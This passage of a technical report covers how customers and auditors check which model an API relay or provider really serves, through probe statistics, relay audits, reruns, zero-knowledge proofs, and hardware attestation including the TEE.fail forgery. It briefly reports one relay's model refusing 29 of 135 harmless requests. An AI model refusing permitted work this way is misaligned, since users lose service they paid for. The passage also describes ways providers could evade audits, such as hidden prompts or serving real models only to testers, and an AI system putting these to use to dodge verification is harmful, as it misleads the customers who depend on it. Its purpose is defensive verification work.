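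The company wants a 5% chance of falsely flagging an honest relay and an 80% chance (the test's power) of catching a dishonest one. It already knows the real model's score, *p₀* = 0.9, and only cares whether the relay scores lower, so it uses a one-sided test. The number of probes it needs is approximately:

```
n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²
```

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%, respectively. If the relay swaps a quarter of requests, the formula gives (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)² / 0.1², or about 69 probes. If it swaps one in twenty, the company needs about 1,470 probes.

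| Share of requests swapped | Relay's expected score | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 70% | 20 |
| One in four | 80% | 69 |
| One in ten | 86% | 386 |
| One in twenty | 88% | 1,471 |

The number of probes needed rises so fast because the formula divides by the square of the gap in scores. Benchmarks are impractical for detecting quantisation for the same reason, because telling 78.17% from 77.84% would take about 97,000 questions. Better probes widen the gap, so fewer are needed. If the substitute answered only 10% of them correctly instead of 50%, the company could detect a swap of one in twenty with 386 probes.

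In practice, a tester will need more probes than the table suggests. If the tester has to estimate the real model's score from an equally large sample, detecting a swap of one in four answers takes about 157 probes at each endpoint, and detecting one in twenty takes about 3,025. The formula also assumes that answers are independent. Asking 25 questions five times each gives less information than asking 125 different questions, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

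The choice of substitute can matter even more than the number of probes. In their study of 20 relays, Wu and colleagues asked 25 questions five times each. They also simulated partial swaps by mixing answers collected from official services. Their test flagged every simulated relay when Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra, but only 4% when GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter and 78% when Luna supplied half. Luna is a cheaper relative of Astra with more recent knowledge, so questions about recent events couldn't separate them. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers picked the questions using answers from the same substitutes.

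Other methods face similar limits. With two rounds of questions, the method of Fang and colleagues reached a 95% detection rate only once the relay sent 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of the same class. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* first measures how well the probes separate the models, then sets the number of requests accordingly. If the auditor has a fingerprint of the substitute, IRIS can also estimate the share of swapped requests. Miao and colleagues made such estimates in simulations by finding the mix of two fingerprints that best explained the relay's answers. For an even mix, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per probe and 3 points with 200.

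All of these estimates depend on the relay treating probes like other requests. If the relay sent short questions to the real model and long, expensive jobs to a cheaper one, short probes would not detect the substitution, no matter how many the company sent.

### The shadow-API audit

Zhang and colleagues studied services they call shadow APIs, which resell access to restricted models in places where the official provider doesn't sell it, and don't document where they get that access. Starting from the code published with papers at two 2024 conferences, they linked 17 of these services to 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Any of the 187 papers may have attributed results to a model that didn't produce them.

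Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap matched 11 of them (45.83%) to a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from its official fingerprint. Some of the mismatches were consistent with an obvious motive. For example, one service's GPT-4o-mini endpoint resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

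Other mismatches are harder to explain as cheating. At one service, the model sold as GPT-5-mini had the fingerprint of GPT-5, a more expensive model, so the substitution would have cost the service money. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A nine-billion-parameter model should have done far worse, so the fingerprint match may be wrong, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform similarly to the real model on standard tasks.

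How many of the 11 failures were real depends on how often LLMmap is wrong. On six endpoints that the researchers set up, it falsely flagged the right model 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. But Fang and colleagues got five false alarms from LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints, a rate that would produce seven or eight among 24. The audit also used model equality testing, which found differences at most of the endpoints that failed. That is good evidence that many of these services behaved differently from the official ones, though the evidence for any particular replacement is weaker.

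In the most troubling result, all three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint but scored about 37% on US medical licensing questions, against 83.82% for Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning cut back or turned off. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

### The 20-relay study

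Wu and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026. The 20 relays they tested offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten relays charged less than the official prices, and ten charged the official prices or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through the relay and through the official API, then compared the shares of correct answers.

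The test flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten for at least one model. Some gaps were large, such as one relay's Opus 5 answering 41% of questions correctly when the official model answered all of them correctly. The difference between the two price groups had a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A stricter way of counting flagged seven cheap relays and one other, with a p-value of 0.02, but the researchers added it after seeing the first result and warn against treating it as stronger evidence. The relays were also not a random sample.

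Other evidence on price is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found no link between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy. Fang and colleagues looked at seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 in two price tiers, and flagged the cheap tier on five platforms and the expensive tier on one. A low price is a good reason to test a relay, but expensive relays are worth testing too.

After 11 to 18 days, Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine had a flag both times and 19 had none either time, but five lost their flag and two gained one. Some of these changes were noise, since three of the five lost flags had rested on small differences. But one change looked real. A relay charging the official price had matched Astra in the first round, so a single test in early October would have cleared it, but in the second round it fell about 25 percentage points behind. Some of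 its answers said the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others answered the same question correctly. That would fit a relay that had begun sending part of its traffic to an older model.

### What a failed test does not show

A failed test shows that the relay's answers differed from the reference answers, but a different model is only one possible reason.

An endpoint that serves the right model can also fail an audit because its instructions or settings have changed. Miao and colleagues tested this and found that GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after large changes, such as a new persona or an instruction to prefer the last option. Even small changes, such as a neutral extra instruction, often caused failures for some models, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after each one.

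Hidden prompts can also make a genuine model look like a substitute. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, the official Opus 5 got 20 of 40 questions right, but only 6 when told to refuse if it didn't know the answer. They also found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. Hidden instructions would explain the surplus, but so would inflated token counts. All five relays had failed the accuracy test in both rounds, so added text may account for some of the failures that look like substitution.

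Caching can mislead a test that asks the same question many times. If a relay saved the real model's first answer and returned it 50 times, a model that normally varies its choices would seem to have a single fixed preference. More frequent refusals can also lower a relay's score. In the second round, Wu and colleagues flagged one relay's Opus 5 only because it had refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, and the difference disappeared when they excluded refusals.

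Passing the test does not prove the model's identity either. The relay may have recognised the probes, swapped too few requests to be detected, or used a model closely related to the real one. Dishonest operators can also imitate a model's fingerprint.

If its relay fails the test, the pump buyer should repeat it with the same settings, check the reported token counts for signs of added text, and try a different kind of probe. If a large gap persists, the company has reason enough to change relays, whatever the cause, because it isn't getting the service it tested and paid for. To accuse the relay of substituting another model, the company would need evidence about the computation itself, which only whoever ran the model can supply.

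## Checking the computation itself: reruns and zero-knowledge proofs

The most direct way to check a computation is to repeat it. If a provider claims to run an open model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an auditor can download the same weights, enter the same prompt and compare the results. The pump buyer can't check Claude Fable 5 this way without its weights, but Anthropic could, and so could an auditor it trusted with them. If the weights must stay secret, the provider can supply a cryptographic proof that anyone can check without them.

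Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but a verifier already has the answer and can run all its tokens through the model together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as writing.

A verifier can also check only a random sample. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model partly on computers that its developers didn't control. The computers' owners earned rewards for valid batches of answers and faced penalties for invalid ones. They couldn't predict which batches the developers would check, so cheating on any batch was risky.

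### Why honest reruns disagree

The same weights and prompt don't always produce exactly the same numbers. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, add long sums in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests they are handling at once.

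These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and got 80 different answers, even with random sampling turned off.

Special software can remove this variation on one fixed type of hardware, and a verifier could then demand an exact match. Across different chips and providers, the verifier has to decide how much error to tolerate. It should also run the provider's answer through the model and measure the disagreement at each position, rather than generate a new answer, which might diverge after one near-tie between tokens.

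### TOPLOC: comparing internal activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce each token. The provider records only the largest ones, which rounding affects least.

1. While the model runs, the provider takes the final layer's activations for the prompt and then once every 32 tokens. From each set it picks the 128 largest.
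2. It treats the position and value of each activation as a point, finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, and stores the polynomial's coefficients. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space that the full activations would need.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and finds its own 128 largest activations. It then uses the polynomial to recover the provider's value at each of those positions.
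4. It compares each pair of values in two parts, the exponent, which sets a number's scale, and the mantissa, which holds its digits. For bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if the remaining mantissas differ too much, with limits of 10 for the mean difference and 8 for the median.

Ong and colleagues based these limits on the errors they measured when the provider and verifier ran the same model on different GPUs and software.

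| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model and prompt | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Every honest run passed and every run in the other rows failed. But the researchers chose the limits after seeing these errors, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be on fresh data. The wide gaps still suggest that the method could catch a host that secretly told the purchasing agent to favour one supplier, provided the verifier knew what the prompt should have been.

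Smaller changes are harder to detect. In preliminary tests, Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model, and they expect light retraining or small prompt edits to be hard to detect too.

A more basic weakness is that the record doesn't show how the provider obtained the text. A provider could have a cheap model write the pump recommendation, run the finished text through the advertised model once, and produce a perfect record. It would still have to pay for that run, which limits the savings.

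### DiFR: comparing the tokens

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by also repeating the random choice of each token. In a common sampling method, the software gives every possible token a score, called a logit, adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. If the customer sets the seed, a verifier can reproduce the noise exactly:

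```
total for token i = logit_i + T × noise_i
penalty = total for the verifier's top token − total for the provider's token
```

Here *T* is the temperature. Suppose the verifier's totals are 9.1 for token A, 9.0 for token B and 4.0 for token C. The penalty is zero if the provider chose A, 0.1 if it chose B and 5.1 if it chose C. Rounding could explain a penalty of 0.1, but 5.1 is much harder to explain. In an honest run more than 98% of tokens match, so text from another source would soon stand out.

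One token is rarely enough to judge by, so the verifier averages the penalties over many. To set the threshold, it runs the right model on every combination of hardware and software it accepts, and computes the same average for many batches of tokens. It can then choose the value that only 1% of these batches exceed. Accepting more kinds of hardware raises the threshold and makes small changes harder to detect.

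The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with two types of GPU counted as honest. The scores measure detection at false alarm rates below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Change by the provider | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
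| Stored context compressed to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, it could detect even the change in temperature from a few thousand tokens. Outsiders who see only the text do far worse, as Cai and colleagues found with compressed copies of models.

Another version of DiFR compares activations, which carry more information per token. The provider and the verifier each shrink their activations to a few numbers with the same random projection, then the results are compared by measuring the distance between them. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. But like TOPLOC, this version doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

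In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues also audited five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens per company. They turned randomness off, so they didn't need to agree on a seed with the companies. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their divergence. As with the tests from outside, a high divergence score shows that the setup differs but not that the provider cheated. A dishonest provider could also evade this audit by serving the right model only when a customer turns randomness off.

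A customer of a closed model doesn't have its weights and, as *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes, also lacks the hidden instructions and the sampling seed. Reruns of closed models are therefore mainly useful to providers, who have their own reasons to run them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a bug had stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens and had gone unnoticed for weeks.

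### Checking a few random steps

A provider can also let a verifier inspect small parts of a run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to the weights and to every activation in the run. The verifier picks a random output value and asks for the activations and weights that produced it. After checking that calculation, the verifier picks one of those activations at random and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input.

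This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the method reliably exposed models that behaved very differently from the right one. It gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof because it relies on an unproven conjecture that a cheating provider can't forge activations that pass. The verifier also sees some of the real weights and activations, so the method isn't zero-knowledge.

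### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A full proof covers every step without revealing the weights. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, define the claim in terms of four public items: the architecture *A*, the prompt *x*, the output *y* and the commitment Com(*W*). The claim is:

```
There exist weights W such that
    W opens Com(W), and
    A with weights W produces y on x.
```

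Opening a commitment means supplying the hidden data that matches it. A provider and a customer would use such a proof as follows.

1. **Commit.** The provider publishes the architecture and a commitment to its weights.
2. **Infer.** The customer sends prompt *x*, and the provider runs the model and returns *y*. If sampling is random, both sides also need to fix the seed.
3. **Prove.** The provider uses the weights and the intermediate results to construct a proof. It can do this later, for only the answers that someone decides to audit.
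4. **Verify.** The customer runs a checking program on the proof and the four public items. The program accepts or rejects without seeing the weights.

Here *x* must contain everything the model received, including hidden instructions. If the provider wants to keep those instructions secret, it can commit to them cryptographically. For the pump recommendation, *x* would contain the supplier's page as the host sent it, whether or not that page was genuine.

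Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a proof can check a multiplication without repeating it in full. Yunxiao Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a random number *z* to combine many equations into one. For a row of inputs *X*, weights *W* and claimed outputs *Y*, the check is:

```
Σ_j z^j × Y_j = Σ_k X_k × (Σ_j z^j × W_kj)
```

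Suppose *X* is (2, 3) and the rows of *W* are (1, 4) and (5, 2). The correct output is (17, 14). With *z* = 10, the left side is 17 + 10 × 14 = 157. The right side is 2 × (1 + 40) + 3 × (5 + 20), also 157. If the provider claimed (17, 15), the left side would be 167 and the check would fail. A provider that knew *z* in advance could choose wrong outputs that still passed the check, such as (7, 15). The proof system therefore draws *z* from a very large range only after the provider has fixed its numbers.

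Other steps, such as the function that turns scores into probabilities, don't reduce to additions and multiplications. Many systems handle them with lookup tables and prove that each result came from the right row. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries and proves each layer of the model separately. Commitments link the proofs, so the output of one layer has to be the input of the next.

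These methods need exact whole numbers, but providers normally run models with rounded floating-point arithmetic. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts the model into an integer version. The provider must also serve this version to customers, or the proofs won't match its answers. On one set of texts, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original had the same most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. A customer who receives a valid proof may be getting a slightly different model from the one used for the published benchmark scores.

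### What proofs cost

Reported times are easy to misread because one proof may cover a single token, one pass through the model or a whole transcript. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as checking time and give 986 seconds as the proving time. Karvonen and colleagues instead report that the commitment took 986 seconds and the proof took 803. The second reading fits better with *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which compares the 803 seconds with its own proving time for zkLLM.

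Both teams multiply these times by 2,000 to estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. That estimate is far too pessimistic, because a provider can commit to its weights once and reuse the commitment, and one pass over a finished text computes the model's scores at every position. If zkLLM's pass covered 2,048 tokens, the length *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* used in its rerun, proving took about 0.4 seconds per token.

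| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One pass | 803 seconds on a GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One pass | About 22 seconds on a CPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | A context of 16 tokens | 104 seconds on 32 CPU threads |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | One pass | About 14 minutes, projected for a GPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | A transcript of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on a GPU |
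| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | The next token after a window of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per window, in batches of 24, on a GPU |

The time for *zkGPT*, a system Qu, Sun and colleagues designed for language models, comes from Solberg's account of it. The DeepProve time is from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which also measured 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. NanoZK's figure is an extrapolation, because Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, compared with 768 in GPT-2 Small. The hardware differs too much to rank the systems, but proofs are clearly getting faster. In 2024 a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took over 13 minutes. In November 2026 Solberg took about a minute and a half to prove a run of a model more than twice as large on a longer text.

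Solberg puts the computing cost of that proof at 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, which is too slow for live chat but fast enough for a supply contract. The proof is about 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one CPU core. Each proof also reveals some information about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. Sable is therefore suitable for auditing open models but not for protecting the weights of closed ones.

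Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, its proofs are about 18.8 MB, and it has handled the largest model in the table, though that model uses only 16.15 billion of its parameters per token. By default, a proof covers one token, the model's most likely next token after the text in the window. An optional check covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser standard. Neither checks random sampling, and the proof still passes if the provider cuts a reply short. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as ordinary serving software takes to read the same text.

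The choice of cryptography also matters if someone may need to rely on a proof years later. NanoZK depends on a mathematical problem that a quantum computer could solve. Sable and FlashProve rely mainly on hashes, which looks safer after the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December.

Song proposes to reduce the work of proving by covering only random pieces of the computation, and to let the provider keep its normal floating-point software. The provider commits to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule, records intermediate values as it serves the answer, and later proves that a sample of them is correct within rounding error. If a share *σ* of the computation is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is (1 − *σ*)^*k*. If half is wrong, 105 checks reduce that chance to 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song wants it that low because a provider could secretly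 try up to 2⁶⁴ times and publish only an attempt that passed.

The default setting, three groups of 105 checks, would catch a provider that sent the whole request to a cheaper model, but one that got just under half the computation wrong could pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The design is also far from proven at commercial scale. With a reduced set of 153 checks, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested another form of sampled proof on Llama 2 70B, but only in a single run.

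### From committed weights to a named model

A proof shows that the provider used the weights it committed to, but not which model those weights belong to. A provider could commit to a cheap model, call it Claude Fable 5 and issue valid proofs for every answer. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues showed that a valid proof does not establish that the provider did the computation a large model requires.

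When a model's weights are public, anyone can check whether a provider used them. For Qwen2.5-32B, a checker can download the published weights, apply Solberg's fixed conversion and recompute the commitment. If the result matches the commitment in the proof, the provider used those weights.

A closed model has no public file to check a commitment against. In NanoZK, the verifier checks the commitment against the announced model identity, but if the provider wrote the announcement, the customer still has to trust the provider. The provider could publish one commitment for all customers when it releases the model. It then couldn't quietly give some of them a different model under the same commitment, though the commitment itself could still be false.

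The commitment would be more useful if an outside evaluator tested the model before release, received proofs with the answers, and published its results next to the commitment. The pump buyer would then know that the recommendation came from the same weights that produced those results. An auditor with access to the weights could also recompute the commitment. Neither method would show what data produced the weights, which would take a separate proof about training.

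### Proving a router's choice

If a customer asks for one fixed model, the provider only has to prove that this model ran. When the customer has agreed to let a router, which is software, choose the model, an answer from a small model may be legitimate, so the customer needs to know whether the router followed its rules.

The systems above prove a model's run but don't prove the choice between separate models. The steps below are derived from those systems' components and don't describe an existing product.

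The provider publishes a commitment to the router's weights, rules and list of candidate models before any request arrives. The list has to include a commitment to each candidate's weights, because if it gave only names, the provider could substitute a different model under the same name.

**Prove the selection.** Suppose the router predicts each model's quality *q* on this prompt, subtracts a penalty for its price *c* in cents, and picks the highest result:

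```
u_i = q_i − 0.02 × c_i
```

| Candidate | Predicted quality | Price in cents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.92 | 10 | 0.72 |
| Medium | 0.88 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Small | 0.71 | 1 | 0.69 |

The provider proves that the committed router produced these predictions from prompt *x*, that it applied the formula correctly, and that 0.80 is at least as high as the other two results. Similar selection proofs already work inside single models. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to 8 of 128 specialist subnetworks in every layer. Solberg's verifier rejected a test proof that used a subnetwork the model had not selected.

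The provider then proves that the weights committed for the selected model, the medium one, produced *y* on *x*. Both proofs must refer to the same prompt and the same entry in the list. Otherwise the provider could prove the selection for an easy prompt and attach that proof to the answer to a hard one.

The complete claim is that some router weights and model weights open the published commitments, that the rules select this model for *x*, and that this model produces *y* on *x*. The provider doesn't have to run or prove the models that weren't selected. Routers are usually much smaller than the models they choose between, so the selection should add little to the total computation.

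To prove a safety fallback like the one from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the provider would also have to commit to the classifier and its threshold, then prove that the classifier flagged this request. A zero-knowledge proof would let it keep the threshold secret from people trying to evade the filter. If the classifier stopped Fable 5 partway through an answer, the proof would also have to cover the partial text. If the request went straight to Opus 4.8 because of an earlier fallback, the provider would have to link the proof to that fallback and show that the hour had not run out.

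Some of a router's inputs are facts about the outside world, such as whether the large model was overloaded at 10:42, which nobody can compute from the prompt and the weights. Unless an independent monitor recorded the load, a provider could falsely claim that the large model was busy and then give a valid proof that its rules required the small one.

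## Using attested hardware to show which model is loaded

A zero-knowledge proof still takes dozens of times as long to produce as the answer it covers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes far less time because it reports only which program the machine loaded. If that program identifies its weights correctly, the customer learns which model answered. Cai and colleagues suggested TEEs as a remedy for the limits of outside tests, but the customer has to trust the chip makers and anyone with physical access to the machine.

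### From the chip to the answer

On current servers the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine (VM), a complete operating system whose memory the processor encrypts to keep out the machine's operator. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. If the pump buyer's provider runs its model in one, the evidence for an answer depends on five steps.

1. The processor hashes the software it loads as the VM starts. This hash, called the measurement, changes if the provider alters the serving program.
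2. The serving program hashes the weights. It usually loads them from disk after the VM has started, so the start-up measurement doesn't cover them.
3. The customer sends a fresh nonce to be included in the report.
4. The processor produces a report containing the measurement, signed with a key whose certificate traces back to the chip maker.
5. The program creates a key pair inside the TEE and signs every response with the private key, which never leaves.

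The report has a field for data that the software supplies. The program can use it to tie the other items to the measurement, then sign each answer:

```
report data = H(nonce, public response key, weight hash)
signature   = Sign(private response key, H(request), H(response))
```

Here *H* is a hash function. The customer recomputes the first hash to check that the nonce, key and weight hash belong to this report, then uses the public key to check the answer. Leaving out any part lets a dishonest provider cheat.

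| What is missing | What the provider could do |
|---|---|
| Measurement of the software | Run a program that reports any weight hash it likes |
| Weight hash | Load a cheaper model into the approved program |
| Chip maker's signature | Write the whole report itself |
| Nonce | Reuse a report from before it changed the model |
| Response key | Show a report from one machine and send answers from another |

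The weight hash is easy to overlook because a valid report about well-known serving software looks complete without it. Phala, which sells access to models running in TEEs, tells customers to compare the model they requested with a measured setting called `--served-model-name`, which is a label. Measuring the label stops the operator from changing it unnoticed, but the operator could still load different weights under the same label unless the measurement also covers the weight files.

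The program also has to hash the same bytes it sends to the GPU. If it checks the file and then reads it again from a disk the provider controls, the provider can swap the file in between. The hash should also cover anything else that changes the model's behaviour, such as small trained add-ons and hidden instructions. A simpler design puts the expected hash in the measured software, which refuses to load other weights. For a closed model, someone independent still has to confirm that the hash belongs to the advertised model, as with the commitments in zero-knowledge proofs.

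A missing response key is just as serious. The provider could keep one machine running the stated model for inspections and use a cheaper machine to answer customers, and every report it showed would still be genuine. An encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE also prevents this, but it gives proof only to the customer on that connection. To show a third party which model recommended the pump supplier, the company needs the signature.

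### Joining the processor and the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, so a report from the main processor isn't enough. Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* describes services that have a valid processor report but whose GPU sits outside the protected area. Whoever controls such a host can access the weights and intermediate results.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. It burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacturing. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found evidence that only one security processor inside the GPU can use this key, and that it signs the GPU's reports. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the two protected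 areas join up:

1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential VM, agrees on a secret key with the GPU. The two use it to encrypt the data that passes between them.
3. The GPU supplies its signed report, and a verifier checks it.
4. Programs can run on the GPU only after this check succeeds.

The customer therefore needs two reports. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a remote party checks Intel's report on the VM together with NVIDIA's report on the GPU. NVIDIA's report describes the device, so the software in the VM still has to provide the weight hash. The VM also configures the GPU, and Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into the VM defeats the GPU's protection too.

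When a model is spread over several GPUs, the traffic between them also needs protection. Hopper doesn't encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so its multi-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one customer. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. But *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) notes that when several customers share a B300 server, a customer can't verify the program that sets up the NVLink network or the tables that route its traffic, and has to trust the host for both.

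Existing Grace Blackwell systems, which combine NVIDIA's own CPUs and GPUs, are due to get a different mode called confidential bare metal. According to Super Protocol (2026), customers who use it will have to build and secure the host operating system and all the software above it, so an auditor would have more code to check.

### What the protection costs

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays come from encrypting and moving data between the VM and the GPU, or between GPUs, and they vary greatly with the workload.

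*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) covers an older GPU, while the other two teams tested Blackwell. The table compares each setup against the same model and hardware type with confidential mode off. Concurrency (requests at once) is the closest measure of batch size for a live service.

| Study and hardware | Model and workload | Requests at once | Metric | Change |
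|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Mistral-7B | 100 | Requests per second | −14% |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 | Requests per second | −17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 64 | Output tokens per second | −39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 to 32 | Throughput | Under 1% either way |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 32 | Output tokens per second | About −3% |
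| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 32 | Output tokens per second | −14% |
| Yin and Wang, B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, default scheduling | 128 | Tokens per second | −21% |
| Yin and Wang, B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, adjusted scheduling | 128 | Tokens per second | −9% |

Wang and colleagues give somewhat larger percentages for the H100 because they divide the gap by the slower speed. They also found that, at a fixed rate of requests, the wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for the larger Qwen model.

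Confidential mode slows the GPU more when software sends it many small jobs. Asad and Grunseid found that each job took about 12 microseconds longer in this mode. With eight requests at once, a Qwen3.5-9B server sent about 185 jobs per step, and its speed fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Larger batches spread this delay over more answers, and bundling the jobs removes most of it.

Standard serving software also tries to copy finished tokens out of the GPU while the next step runs. Confidential mode prevents this overlap, so the software on the B300 was wasting time setting it up. When Yin and Wang turned the feature off, throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Almost all of the remaining gap came from working without overlap, which also slowed the unprotected server when they turned the feature off there.

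When a model is split across several GPUs, short answers have a large relative slowdown because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading the prompt, and that delay is spread over little generation time. Moving saved context back onto the GPU can cause an even larger slowdown. In one test by Yin and Wang, it lengthened the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. The relative loss is larger on faster chips because they speed up the calculations but not the transfers. The same serving setup lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on a B300.

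Yin and Wang work for Phala, and most of their B300 figures come from single runs, which are enough to show a 20% gap but not a 1% one. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, repeated their 3% measurement five times in each of two sessions, but left out the time for attestation and VM startup. Even so, a 39% loss means about 1.6 times as much GPU time per answer, far less than a zero-knowledge proof needs.

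### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge this evidence. The researchers built a device for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand equipment, that observes traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date.

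With such a key, the researchers could sign a report describing any software they liked, for a computer with no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA report from a GPU in another computer as their own. This worked because NVIDIA's reports aren't tied to a particular VM, as Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains. Normally the measured software in the VM checks which GPU it is connected to, but a forged processor report removes that safeguard. The researchers' GPU workloads passed NVIDIA attestation while running outside any TEE, and one of the applications they tested was a chat interface for a language model.

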